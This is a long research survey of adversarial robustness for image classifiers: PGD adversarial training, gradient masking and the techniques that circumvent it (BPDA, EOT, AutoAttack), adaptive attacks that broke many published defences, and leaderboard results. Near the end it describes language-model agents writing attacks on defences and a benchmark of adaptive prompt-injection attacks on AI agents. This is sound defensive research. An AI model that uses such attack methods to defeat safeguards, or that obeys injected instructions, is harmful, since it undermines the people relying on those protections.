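The sentence about secure networks is too vague to judge as right or wrong. It could refer to an MNIST classifier that withstands changes of 0.3 per pixel, or to a vision system that no attacker can fool into crashing a car. Mądry and colleagues cited autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection as reasons for their work, but their experiments used two small image datasets and mostly measured perturbations in one norm. Four of their other claims are specific enough to compare with later evidence.

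1. PGD solves the inner problem well enough. This was a conjecture, which they supported with the restart experiments. It would be wrong if a better attack, working within the same budget, found adversarial examples for many of the images that had withstood PGD.
2. A network that is robust to PGD is robust to every first-order attack, meaning every attack that relies on gradients. They called this a conjecture too, but then made a forecast from it: PGD training would protect against "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches".
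3. Further work will make CIFAR-10 networks robust. They wrote that exploring this direction "will lead to adversarially robust networks for this dataset". This is a forecast, though it has no date and no target accuracy.
4. The guarantee covers a stated set of perturbations, and researchers can later move to better sets. The first half is true by definition if the worst-case loss really is low. The second half was a hope. They called richer measures of how similar two images look "an important direction for future research".

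The claim about first-order attacks could hold even if PGD often missed the true maximum, as long as other gradient-based methods missed it too. Mądry and colleagues compared this to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. Most optimization in machine learning uses gradient methods, so they considered it natural to assume that attackers would be limited to them. They expected this assumption to cover many attackers without access to the gradients as well, since such an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the output changes.

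### What Mądry and colleagues did not claim

They did not claim to have proved either network robust and did not report results on ImageNet. They tested the networks against some ℓ2 attacks, with encouraging results on MNIST, but made no general claim about other kinds of perturbation.

In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a 2017 talk at Stanford, Mądry said that truly robust machine learning "might be possible after all". He called the MNIST results "pretty satisfying" and said that CIFAR-10 needed more work. His "key caveat" was that the group had checked its attacks only against other first-order methods, so much better attacks could exist that such methods cannot easily find. His open questions included other datasets, different attack models and attacks that do not use derivatives. The group had released its MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and invited other researchers to break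 them.

Mądry summed up the approach as "If you can reliably attack it, you can also reliably defend". The reasoning is that an attack that always finds the worst perturbation also supplies the best training examples. But a defense learned on training images may not carry over to new ones. PGD reliably attacked the CIFAR-10 network, and training removed every error that PGD could find on the training images, yet the network still failed on more than half of the test images under attack.

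### How far the expectation spread

By 2018, the min-max approach was being taught at universities. In *Machine Learning*, a lecture at MIT that year, Mądry described adversarial examples alongside poisoned training data and stolen models, asked "Are we doomed?", and then presented robust optimization as a way forward. He wrote of "reliably* robust models", with an asterisk, and said that the group had no proof of security and that verification was hard "for now". He was still optimistic, concluding, "This will require a lot of work but we can get there".

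That December, in their NeurIPS tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter answered the question "No", but wrote that researchers would have to rethink how they do machine learning. They also explained why robust networks might generalize so poorly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had constructed a classification problem in which a single training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, but doing better than chance under attack requires a number of examples that grows with the number of input dimensions.

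A slide titled "Adversarial Robustness is Not Free" listed a need for more data, harder optimization, larger models and a possible loss of ordinary accuracy. Mądry and Kolter called the choice of which perturbations to allow an important question "that we put aside", because a model must at least cope with changes that are small in a norm. They advised people not to fully trust a model's predictions for the time being.

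DeepMind's researchers shared the goal but emphasized verification more. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues treated adversarial examples as bugs, meaning behaviour that violates a specification. They warned that many models had looked robust against weak attacks and then scored essentially 0% against stronger ones, so they wanted training methods that did not depend on an attack.

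Their method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every value in the network. Suppose a unit doubles one pixel value and subtracts another, the pixels are 0.5 and 0.3, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The output is 0.7 on the original image and must lie between 0.4 and 1.0 after any allowed change. Repeating this calculation through every layer gives a range for each logit. If the true label's lowest possible logit is above the highest possible logit of every other label, no allowed change can make the network misclassify the image. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so the method may fail to confirm that a robust network is robust. Kohli and colleagues trained networks to keep these ranges tight, and reported lower provable error rates than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

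Kohli and colleagues saw small image perturbations as "an excellent testbed" for a much wider programme. In tests of agents that learn by trial and error, their adversarial search took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find. Some agents navigated mazes as well as humans on average but failed completely on surprisingly simple ones. Kohli and colleagues wrote that "much more work is needed" and did not predict when the problem would be solved.

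The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours presented the same research as a way to catch rare failures before an AI system goes into use. Researchers who worried about far more capable AI were attracted to it for the same reason. In early 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the difficulty of guaranteeing worst-case behaviour was one of the most likely reasons that aligning machine-learning systems might prove impossible. He hoped to overcome it with adversarial training, formal verification and tools for inspecting a model's internal computation, probably in combination. In adversarial training, an adversary would search for inputs that lead to catastrophe, and training would remove the failures it found.

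Christiano saw that a search for failures could never be complete. If the Nth failure appeared after 2ᴺ seconds, for example, a day of searching would find 16 failures and a year would find only 24. He therefore wanted to give the adversary more help, such as access to the model's internal computation. He mainly wanted to prevent "malign" failures, in which a system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out every "benign" failure, which include erratic mistakes and openings for an outside attacker. Most adversarial examples for image classifiers are benign in this sense, so he was not predicting that adversarial training would eliminate them.

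*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a research agenda written at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, presents a version of adversarial training as the most promising approach to inner alignment. Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained model pursue the goal its developers trained it for. The agenda addresses models that perform well throughout training but behave unacceptably on some input after deployment.

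According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, the safety community often assumed that adversarial robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable and general. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, expected ordinary training to leave networks vulnerable.

### Doubts at the time

Some researchers doubted that surviving attacks could ever establish security. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a June 2017 post on the machine-learning security blog CleverHans, expressed hope that better defences would arrive "in the near future", but noted that they would make testing less informative. Tests expose a weak model quickly, but a stronger one may pass every known test and still have adversarial examples, so a guarantee would almost certainly require formal verification.

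In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow, who had helped start the field, questioned whether it was studying the right problem. He called norm-bounded perturbations a "toy game" and "not a current, applied security problem". Researchers keep the perturbations small so that they can assume an altered image keeps its original label, without asking a person to label every attack, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within that limit. Goodfellow still thought the game worth studying because defenders had found even this simple version extremely difficult to win.

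Goodfellow attributed the difficulty to the order in which the attacker and defender act. The defender usually wins if the attacker has to choose a method first, because the defender can train on the resulting examples, but in 2018 he considered the problem unsolved when the attacker can adapt to the finished model. He also argued that a defence which lowers clean accuracy is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. On the 2017 figures for CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network makes fewer errors than the ordinary one only if more than about 16% of inputs are adversarial.

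Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, objected to the min-max objective itself. It averages over images and takes the worst case only over the perturbations of each image, but an attacker may be able to choose the image too. He considered an attacker who submits ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that image repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues had described this "test set attack" in 2018. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate, the attacker needs 50 tries on average to find one misclassified image. If the attacker has 10,000 tries in all, the other 9,950 succeed, which gives an error rate of about 99.5%.

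PGD training makes this attack slightly easier, because it raises the error rate on ordinary images. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network gets 12.7% of them wrong, so an attacker would need only about eight tries. Goodfellow concluded that adversarial training was "not useful for resisting true worst case attacks that occur in practice", though he still valued it for helping models cope with changes in their data. He thought certified defences had the same weakness, because they also produce a fixed model that repeats its mistakes. He proposed that researchers look for models that keep changing after deployment, so that an attacker cannot reuse a mistake that worked once.

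## How PGD-trained models fared against stronger attacks

Goodfellow doubted that small norm-bounded perturbations were the right problem to study. Within that problem, two of the 2017 conjectures held up well: that PGD comes close to the worst allowed perturbation, and that a network which withstands PGD also withstands other gradient-based attacks. Researchers tested both for years with stronger attacks on the same networks, which lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for the MNIST network and 3.0 for the CIFAR-10 network. Most other defences did much worse. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

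### The public challenges

In their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their networks, and they ran two contests for this, one for each dataset. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, changing each pixel by no more than the limit used in training. At first the organizers published the training code but kept the networks' weights secret, so entrants had to use transfer attacks. The best of these reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 92.76%.

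Mądry and colleagues released the weights of their MNIST model in October 2017 and ranked white-box attacks on it until they closed the contest in May 2022. The table shows how the record fell.

| Date | Attack on the MNIST network (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | One run of 100-step PGD | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | 100-step PGD with 50 random restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Gradient attack on the difference between two logits | 88.85% |
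| August 2019 | MultiTargeted, which aims at several wrong labels | 88.36% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 88.25% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The network misclassified 290 more images when PGD was run fifty times instead of once. The best attack that anyone submitted over the next four years added only another 162 errors. Each figure is for a single submission, so combining several attacks would probably lower accuracy a little further.

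In the first attack listed in the CIFAR-10 contest, in December 2017, 20-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 47.04%. The paper reported 45.8% for the same attack, evidently on a different training run. By August 2018, the leaderboard kept by Mądry and colleagues listed 45.21% for PGD with ten restarts and 44.71% for a newer method, the Distributionally Adversarial Attack. In 2020 AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04%, which RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, still lists as the best known result for this network. The total decline was 300 of the 4,704 images that had withstood the first attack, or about 6%.

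### Gradient masking and its three forms

A network can also score well on robustness tests because the attacks used in them are broken. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the description of a 2018 contest, calls this a core problem in measuring robustness and notes that most attacks fail because of side effects such as gradient masking. Biggio's flat classifiers and defensive distillation were early cases. By 2018 most defenders tested against PGD or a similar attack, and some new defences seemed to survive it.

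*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences. It used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and found three forms, each of which takes a different technique to overcome.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that calculus cannot handle. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves all the bits as they were, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but substitutes a smooth approximation of the awkward step when computing the gradient. If the step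 is a filter g that hardly alters the image, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can simply treat it as doing nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many iterations the errors matter little.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness. One defence for ImageNet randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a perturbation computed for one resizing might fail on the next. Its designers tested an attack over a small fixed set of resizings, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over fresh random draws at every step. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times out of ten.

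PixelDefend uses a generative model to "purify" an image, pixel by pixel, before it reaches the classifier. Differentiating through such a long computation multiplies so many factors that the gradient vanishes or explodes. One general remedy is to search only among images that the purifier leaves unchanged, which removes the purifier from the gradient calculation. BPDA was enough against PixelDefend, and it cut the accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of a PGD-trained classifier made it no more robust than the classifier was by itself.

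### The test that PGD training passed

Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of a masked gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

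A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be getting stuck. In the published results for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box attack that used examples transferred from another network. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding.

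Seven of the nine defences, all from the 2018 ICLR conference, depended on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially, within the threat model the defenders had chosen. PGD training was one of the two exceptions. Their attacks left it at 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its published results, and they noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks on the list. The other exception, cascade adversarial training, was a similar method but much weaker. It kept about 15% accuracy at half the usual budget, compared with over 70% for a PGD-trained network.

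Athalye, Carlini and Wagner believed that PGD training "does not cause obfuscated gradients", which is a weaker claim than that the network is secure. They pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. They also noted that others had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited robustness to perturbations measured in other ways.

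They closed by advising defenders to state a realistic threat model and a claim that others can test, such as 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against a white-box attacker, and to release their code and trained model. Making an attack slower does not count as robustness. They also advised defenders to attack the finished defence themselves with full knowledge of how it works, and to count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools it on images 21 to 50. Robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but 50% against both.

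### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even evaluations meant to follow a well-known set of guidelines from 2019 could badly overestimate a defence's robustness. They blamed the need to tune each attack by hand. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

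Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which removes the need to choose a step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step. If the step is too large, the attack jumps back and forth over a peak in the loss, and if it is too small, the attack stays near its starting point. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget, or 16/255 in the standard CIFAR-10 setting, and adds part of the previous update to each new one. With 100 iterations, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the whole allowed set, and the smaller later ones search more finely around the best point.

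The two versions maximize different losses. One uses cross-entropy, which has a weakness. Suppose, for example, that a network gives three labels the logits 5, 4 and 1, and the first label is correct. The probabilities are then 72%, 27% and 1%. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that label's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct label, so the gradient is (−0.28, 0.27, 0.01).

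Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, because the logits stay in the same order. But the probabilities become 99.995%, 0.005% and practically zero, and the gradient at the logits shrinks to about (−0.00005, 0.00005, 0). The logits now respond ten times as strongly to the pixels, which offsets a little of this, but the gradient that reaches the pixels is still about 600 times smaller. PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the gradient's sign, so it may still work. If the factor is 1,000, however, the second label's probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so it has no sign for PGD to follow and the attack does not move.

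Croce and Hein's replacement is the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the true label. In the example, DLR is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −(50 − 40)/(50 − 10), which is still −0.25, and leaves the gradient with respect to the pixels unchanged. DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly and is positive only when it misclassifies it. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong labels in turn.

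The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best ordinary form of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8% across 43 defended networks. Auto-PGD left 54.0% with the same loss and 48.5% with DLR. For one published CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD left 79.7% and the targeted DLR version left 41.2%. Nearly all of that network's gradient entries were zero because its logits were so large. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. Carlini and Wagner had used the same fix against defensive distillation in 2016.

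The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At each step, it treats the boundary between the true label and a chosen wrong one as flat near the current point and moves towards that boundary. It succeeds if the final perturbation is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses the network's output scores to decide which to keep, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It serves as a check on the other three because it uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it.

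### How much plain PGD had missed

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defences. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. For the other defence, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that of a PGD attack that used far more computation. The table gives the results for Mądry and colleagues' two challenge networks.

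| Attack | CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) | MNIST (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 88.50% |

On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy differs by no more than half a percentage point across the three gradient attacks, although they maximize different quantities, and the attack without gradients is much less effective. A network with masked gradients would probably show the opposite pattern. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore better evidence for PGD training than the failure of any single attack.

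On MNIST, however, the gradient-free Square Attack beat every gradient attack in the set. This is one of the five symptoms of gradient masking. The likely cause is the thresholding that Mądry and colleagues found in the network's first layer, since a pixel below the threshold doesn't affect the output and so has no gradient. The effect is small, and gradient attacks with better starting points or better-chosen targets later cut the network's accuracy to about 88.1% on the challenge leaderboard, slightly below Square Attack's best entry. Gradient-free attacks have therefore gained no lasting advantage on this network, as Mądry and colleagues had expected.

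The conjecture that PGD is the strongest first-order attack does not hold for every network. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with an unusual loss and no adversarial examples, kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The same attack with the DLR loss, also a first-order method, cut accuracy to 0.0%. Plain PGD comes close to being the strongest on networks trained against it, probably because that training removes the irregularities in the loss that would make PGD fail. The conjecture is a much less reliable guide to testing other defences.

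Even 44.04% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Some networks trained for verification also have a proven lower bound. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and 32.64% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein report a similar MNIST network with a proven 93.32%, and 93.96% under AutoAttack. The true value lies between the two figures, so AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy by less than a percentage point in both cases. It may be less accurate on a PGD-trained network, which is harder to verify. On MNIST, a network trained for provable guarantees had overtaken the PGD-trained one by 2020, even when robustness was measured by attacks.

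### Modifications that collapsed

Between 2018 and 2020, many papers reported improvements on PGD training. The table compares some of them with the original on CIFAR-10. The last column gives RobustBench's best known figure, which accounts for attacks designed for each specific defence.

| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
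| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Four of the five modifications beat PGD training on the reported figures, but all five are worse on the corrected ones. Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training are variants of adversarial training and give some robustness, but their designers measured it with attacks that were too weak. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the feature-scattering network at 64.4% accuracy, and changing the loss to targeted DLR lowered this to 37.3%.

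The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to mask gradients. In each layer it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which units stay active and change the output abruptly. FAB failed on every image that the network had classified correctly. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, lower than either version of Auto-PGD did.

Some improvements on the original PGD-trained model were real. Croce and Hein found that the most robust networks all used variations or refinements of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of several of these networks fell from its originally reported value by no more than the original model's had.

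### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

As defenders began to take the advice about adaptive attacks seriously, the share of defences tested against them rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, examined whether the results had become trustworthy. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them.

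The stronger attacks needed no new techniques, and one consisted mostly of running PGD properly. The original evaluation of an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks used ten steps, each one tenth of the budget, which was barely enough to move from the original image to the edge of the allowed set. The ensemble had 48% accuracy under this attack at the small budget of ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different attack succeeded on the remaining images.

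Other evaluations used attacks with the wrong goal. One defence gave each class its own detector, which rejects images that don't seem to belong to that class. Its designers tested it by trying to fool all the detectors at once, but an attacker only has to fool the detector for the label the network chooses. Targeting one wrong label at a time and keeping the best result reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found that many of the original evaluations had used inconsistent losses.

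Readers could have caught warning signs in some papers. A defence based on error-correcting codes was reported to have nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. At ε = 0.031, Tramèr and colleagues cut its accuracy from 57% to 5%.

Four of the thirteen papers give a direct comparison with adversarial training. An adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all added had a reported accuracy of 50%, which fell to 0.16% under stronger attacks. The accuracy of Mixup Inference, which blends each input with random other images, fell from a reported 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the adversarially trained network it was built on. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, made adversarial training less effective. A classifier built from adversarially trained detectors reached 37%, slightly below standard adversarial training.

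Tramèr and colleagues explain why such a combination can be worse than adversarial training alone. If the added component interferes with the attack used in training, the network trains on harmless perturbations and never learns to withstand strong ones. The component also interferes with the defenders' tests, so they miss that the network has little robustness against an attacker who gets around the component. PGD training has an advantage here because it adds nothing that could interfere with the attack.

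They also disagreed with Croce and Hein about automation. They argued that no fixed set of tests can be sufficient, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of the same thirteen defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partially, while their hand-built attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial inputs. Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

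### MeanSparse and later corrections

RobustBench scores each network with AutoAttack, flags results that look unreliable, and lowers the score when someone finds a better attack. For most of the networks near the top of the leaderboard, the final score is the same as the AutoAttack score or differs by a few hundredths of a point. Most of the larger corrections are to networks with an added component.

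One such component is a block based on differential equations, which its designers added to an existing robust network in 2021. The modified network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% on adversarial examples computed on the original network and transferred to the modified one, below the original network's own score of 66.56%.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserts an operator before each activation function of a network that has already been adversarially trained. The operator replaces any feature value close to that feature's mean with the mean itself. If a feature has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the threshold is 0.2 standard deviations, every value between 1.8 and 2.2 becomes 2.0. Amini and colleagues reasoned that these small variations carry little information about the label but can be exploited by an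 attacker. The method raised the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network at the time from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, a new record, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

The operator's output is constant near the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks gradients, but their two checks on a small network suggested that most of the gain was real. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the operator raised accuracy from 57.4% to as much as 61.5%. For the second check, they designed an adaptive attack that penalized any change the operator would block. It lowered the modified network's accuracy only from 55.5% to 55.3%, still well above the unmodified network's 51.6%.

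RobustBench now lists the record-setting network at 73.10%, after an attack that combined Auto-PGD with BPDA, the 2018 technique for shattered gradients. That is 0.6 points below the same network without MeanSparse. A second modified network dropped from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of its base network. MeanSparse therefore seems to have added no robustness to either. Amini and colleagues' adaptive attack had added a penalty to the loss but apparently still computed its gradient through MeanSparse, so it lacked a useful direction wherever MeanSparse was active. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly warned against extra loss terms, because each one makes an attack harder to optimize and adds another way for it to fail.

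### Attempts to automate the attacker

The correction to MeanSparse depended on someone trying a known technique. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents could do this work. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 working implementations of defences from research papers and asked language-model agents to write attacks on them. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced accuracy to below half the clean accuracy.

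The best agent in March 2025, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11 of the 51 defences. Each attack had four stages. The agent got 31 defences running, made 22 of them differentiable, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and extended that attack to PGD on 11. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never correctly identified a way around them. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that the version did not have. On 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises, an agent running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 18 times. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

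The agents' low success rate also partly reflects real robustness. They cut the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 2%, but three variants of adversarial training (TRADES, AWP and MART) kept between 57% and 62%. Under the benchmark's rules, TRADES would count as broken only if its accuracy fell below about 43%. AutoAttack leaves it at 53.1%, and no published attack comes near the threshold.

Researchers have since applied the same lesson to defences for AI agents. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or email. It replaces a fixed list of attacks with an automated attacker that adapts to each defence without access to the model's weights. In tests of ten defences on five models, fixed benchmarks often overestimated how well the defences worked, and many were either insecure or made the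 agent much less useful.

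## How far robust accuracy rose on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Years of stronger attacks lowered the 2017 CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by only three points, to 44.04%. That figure is therefore a solid baseline for judging another of the four claims, the forecast that further work would make networks robust on this dataset. By 2024 the best network on RobustBench had reached 73.71% at the same budget of 8/255, so the share of test images that an attack can get misclassified had fallen from 56% to 26%. Mądry and colleagues had at first expected the improvement to come from larger networks. Larger networks did help, but mostly when trained on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

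### The CIFAR-10 record

The table shows five networks that held the record. In the name WideResNet-70-16, for example, 70 is the number of layers and 16 is how many times wider they are than in the basic design.

| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
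| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Unlabelled photographs | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated images | 73.71% |

The 2019 network, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* by Carmon and colleagues, is slightly smaller than the 2017 one and scored 15 points higher. Part of that gain came from a better training loss, TRADES, which combines the loss on clean images with a penalty on how much a perturbation changes the network's output. TRADES reached 53.1% without added images.

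In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal and colleagues trained networks of several sizes with and without added photographs. Without them, WideResNet-34-20 reached 56.82% robust accuracy and the much deeper WideResNet-70-16 only 57.14%. With them, WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.87%. The added photographs raised the largest network's accuracy by almost nine points, and extra depth helped little until they were added.

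*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* set the 2023 record by replacing the photographs with generated images. The 2024 record came from training a larger network on six times as many generated images. Smaller gains came in between, including a rise to 66.56% in March 2021 from better data augmentation and to 71.07% in 2023 from a redesigned architecture.

The best network on RobustBench trained without added images, real or generated, reaches 58.09%. So better training on the original 50,000 images accounts for about 14 of the 30 points gained since 2017. The other 16 points required more images and larger networks to make use of them.

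### Why robustness takes more data

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD on every training image but often failed on new ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that this gap can arise for a purely statistical reason, whatever the network or training method.

Their main example, the Gaussian model, has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The first class is centred on a hidden vector θ* of length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, and the second on −θ*. Each example is its class centre plus Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ in every coordinate grows in proportion to the fourth root of d.

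If d = 10,000, every entry of θ* is 1 or −1, and σ = 5, a learner can use a single example x with label y to build a linear classifier with weights w = y·x. Each weight is a poor estimate because the noise has a standard deviation of 5, while the true value is only 1 or −1. But over 10,000 coordinates, the contributions of the true values add up and the noise mostly cancels. The margin on a new example averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

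An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε lowers this margin by ε‖w‖₁, as for any linear classifier. Here the noise has inflated the weights to an average size of about 4, so ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700. A budget of 0.25 therefore removes about 10,200, which is more than the average margin of 10,000, and the classifier gets about half of new examples wrong. If the learner instead averages y·x over 100 examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to 0.5 and ‖w‖₁ falls to about 10,100. The same attack then removes about 2,500 from the margin, and the classifier withstands it.

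The hundred examples in this case equal √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in general, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for budgets ε up to 0.25 that are not vanishingly small. They also proved that below a number proportional to ε²√d / log d, the robust accuracy of any learning method is hardly better than guessing.

The proof of this lower bound assumes an attacker who uses the training examples to compute the best estimate of θ*. When there are few examples, the entries of this estimate are small. The attacker subtracts the estimate from every new example of the first class and adds it to every new example of the second. Judging only from the training data, both classes then have the same centre, so no classifier can separate them. The attack works as long as no entry of the estimate exceeds ε. More training data brings the estimate closer to θ*, and its entries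 grow until the shift exceeds this limit.

Real images do not follow a Gaussian model, and Schmidt and colleagues used a second model to explain why MNIST was so much easier. In that model every coordinate is either +1 or −1, much like MNIST's pixels. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds its inputs again needs only a single example to become robust. A linear classifier cannot round and still needs many more. Adding a thresholding layer to MNIST networks greatly reduced the data they needed to become robust, but the same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

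They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes from three datasets. The clearest result came from SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, where ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 was too small for either to level off. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might not contain enough images to train a standard convolutional network robustly, and the later records support this.

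### Robust overfitting

Lack of data also affects how accuracy changes during training. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter tracked accuracy under attack on both training and test images. Training accuracy rose until the end, but test accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined for the rest of the run, which they called robust overfitting. Ordinary image classifiers rarely show it, since their test accuracy usually holds steady or improves even after they fit the training set perfectly.

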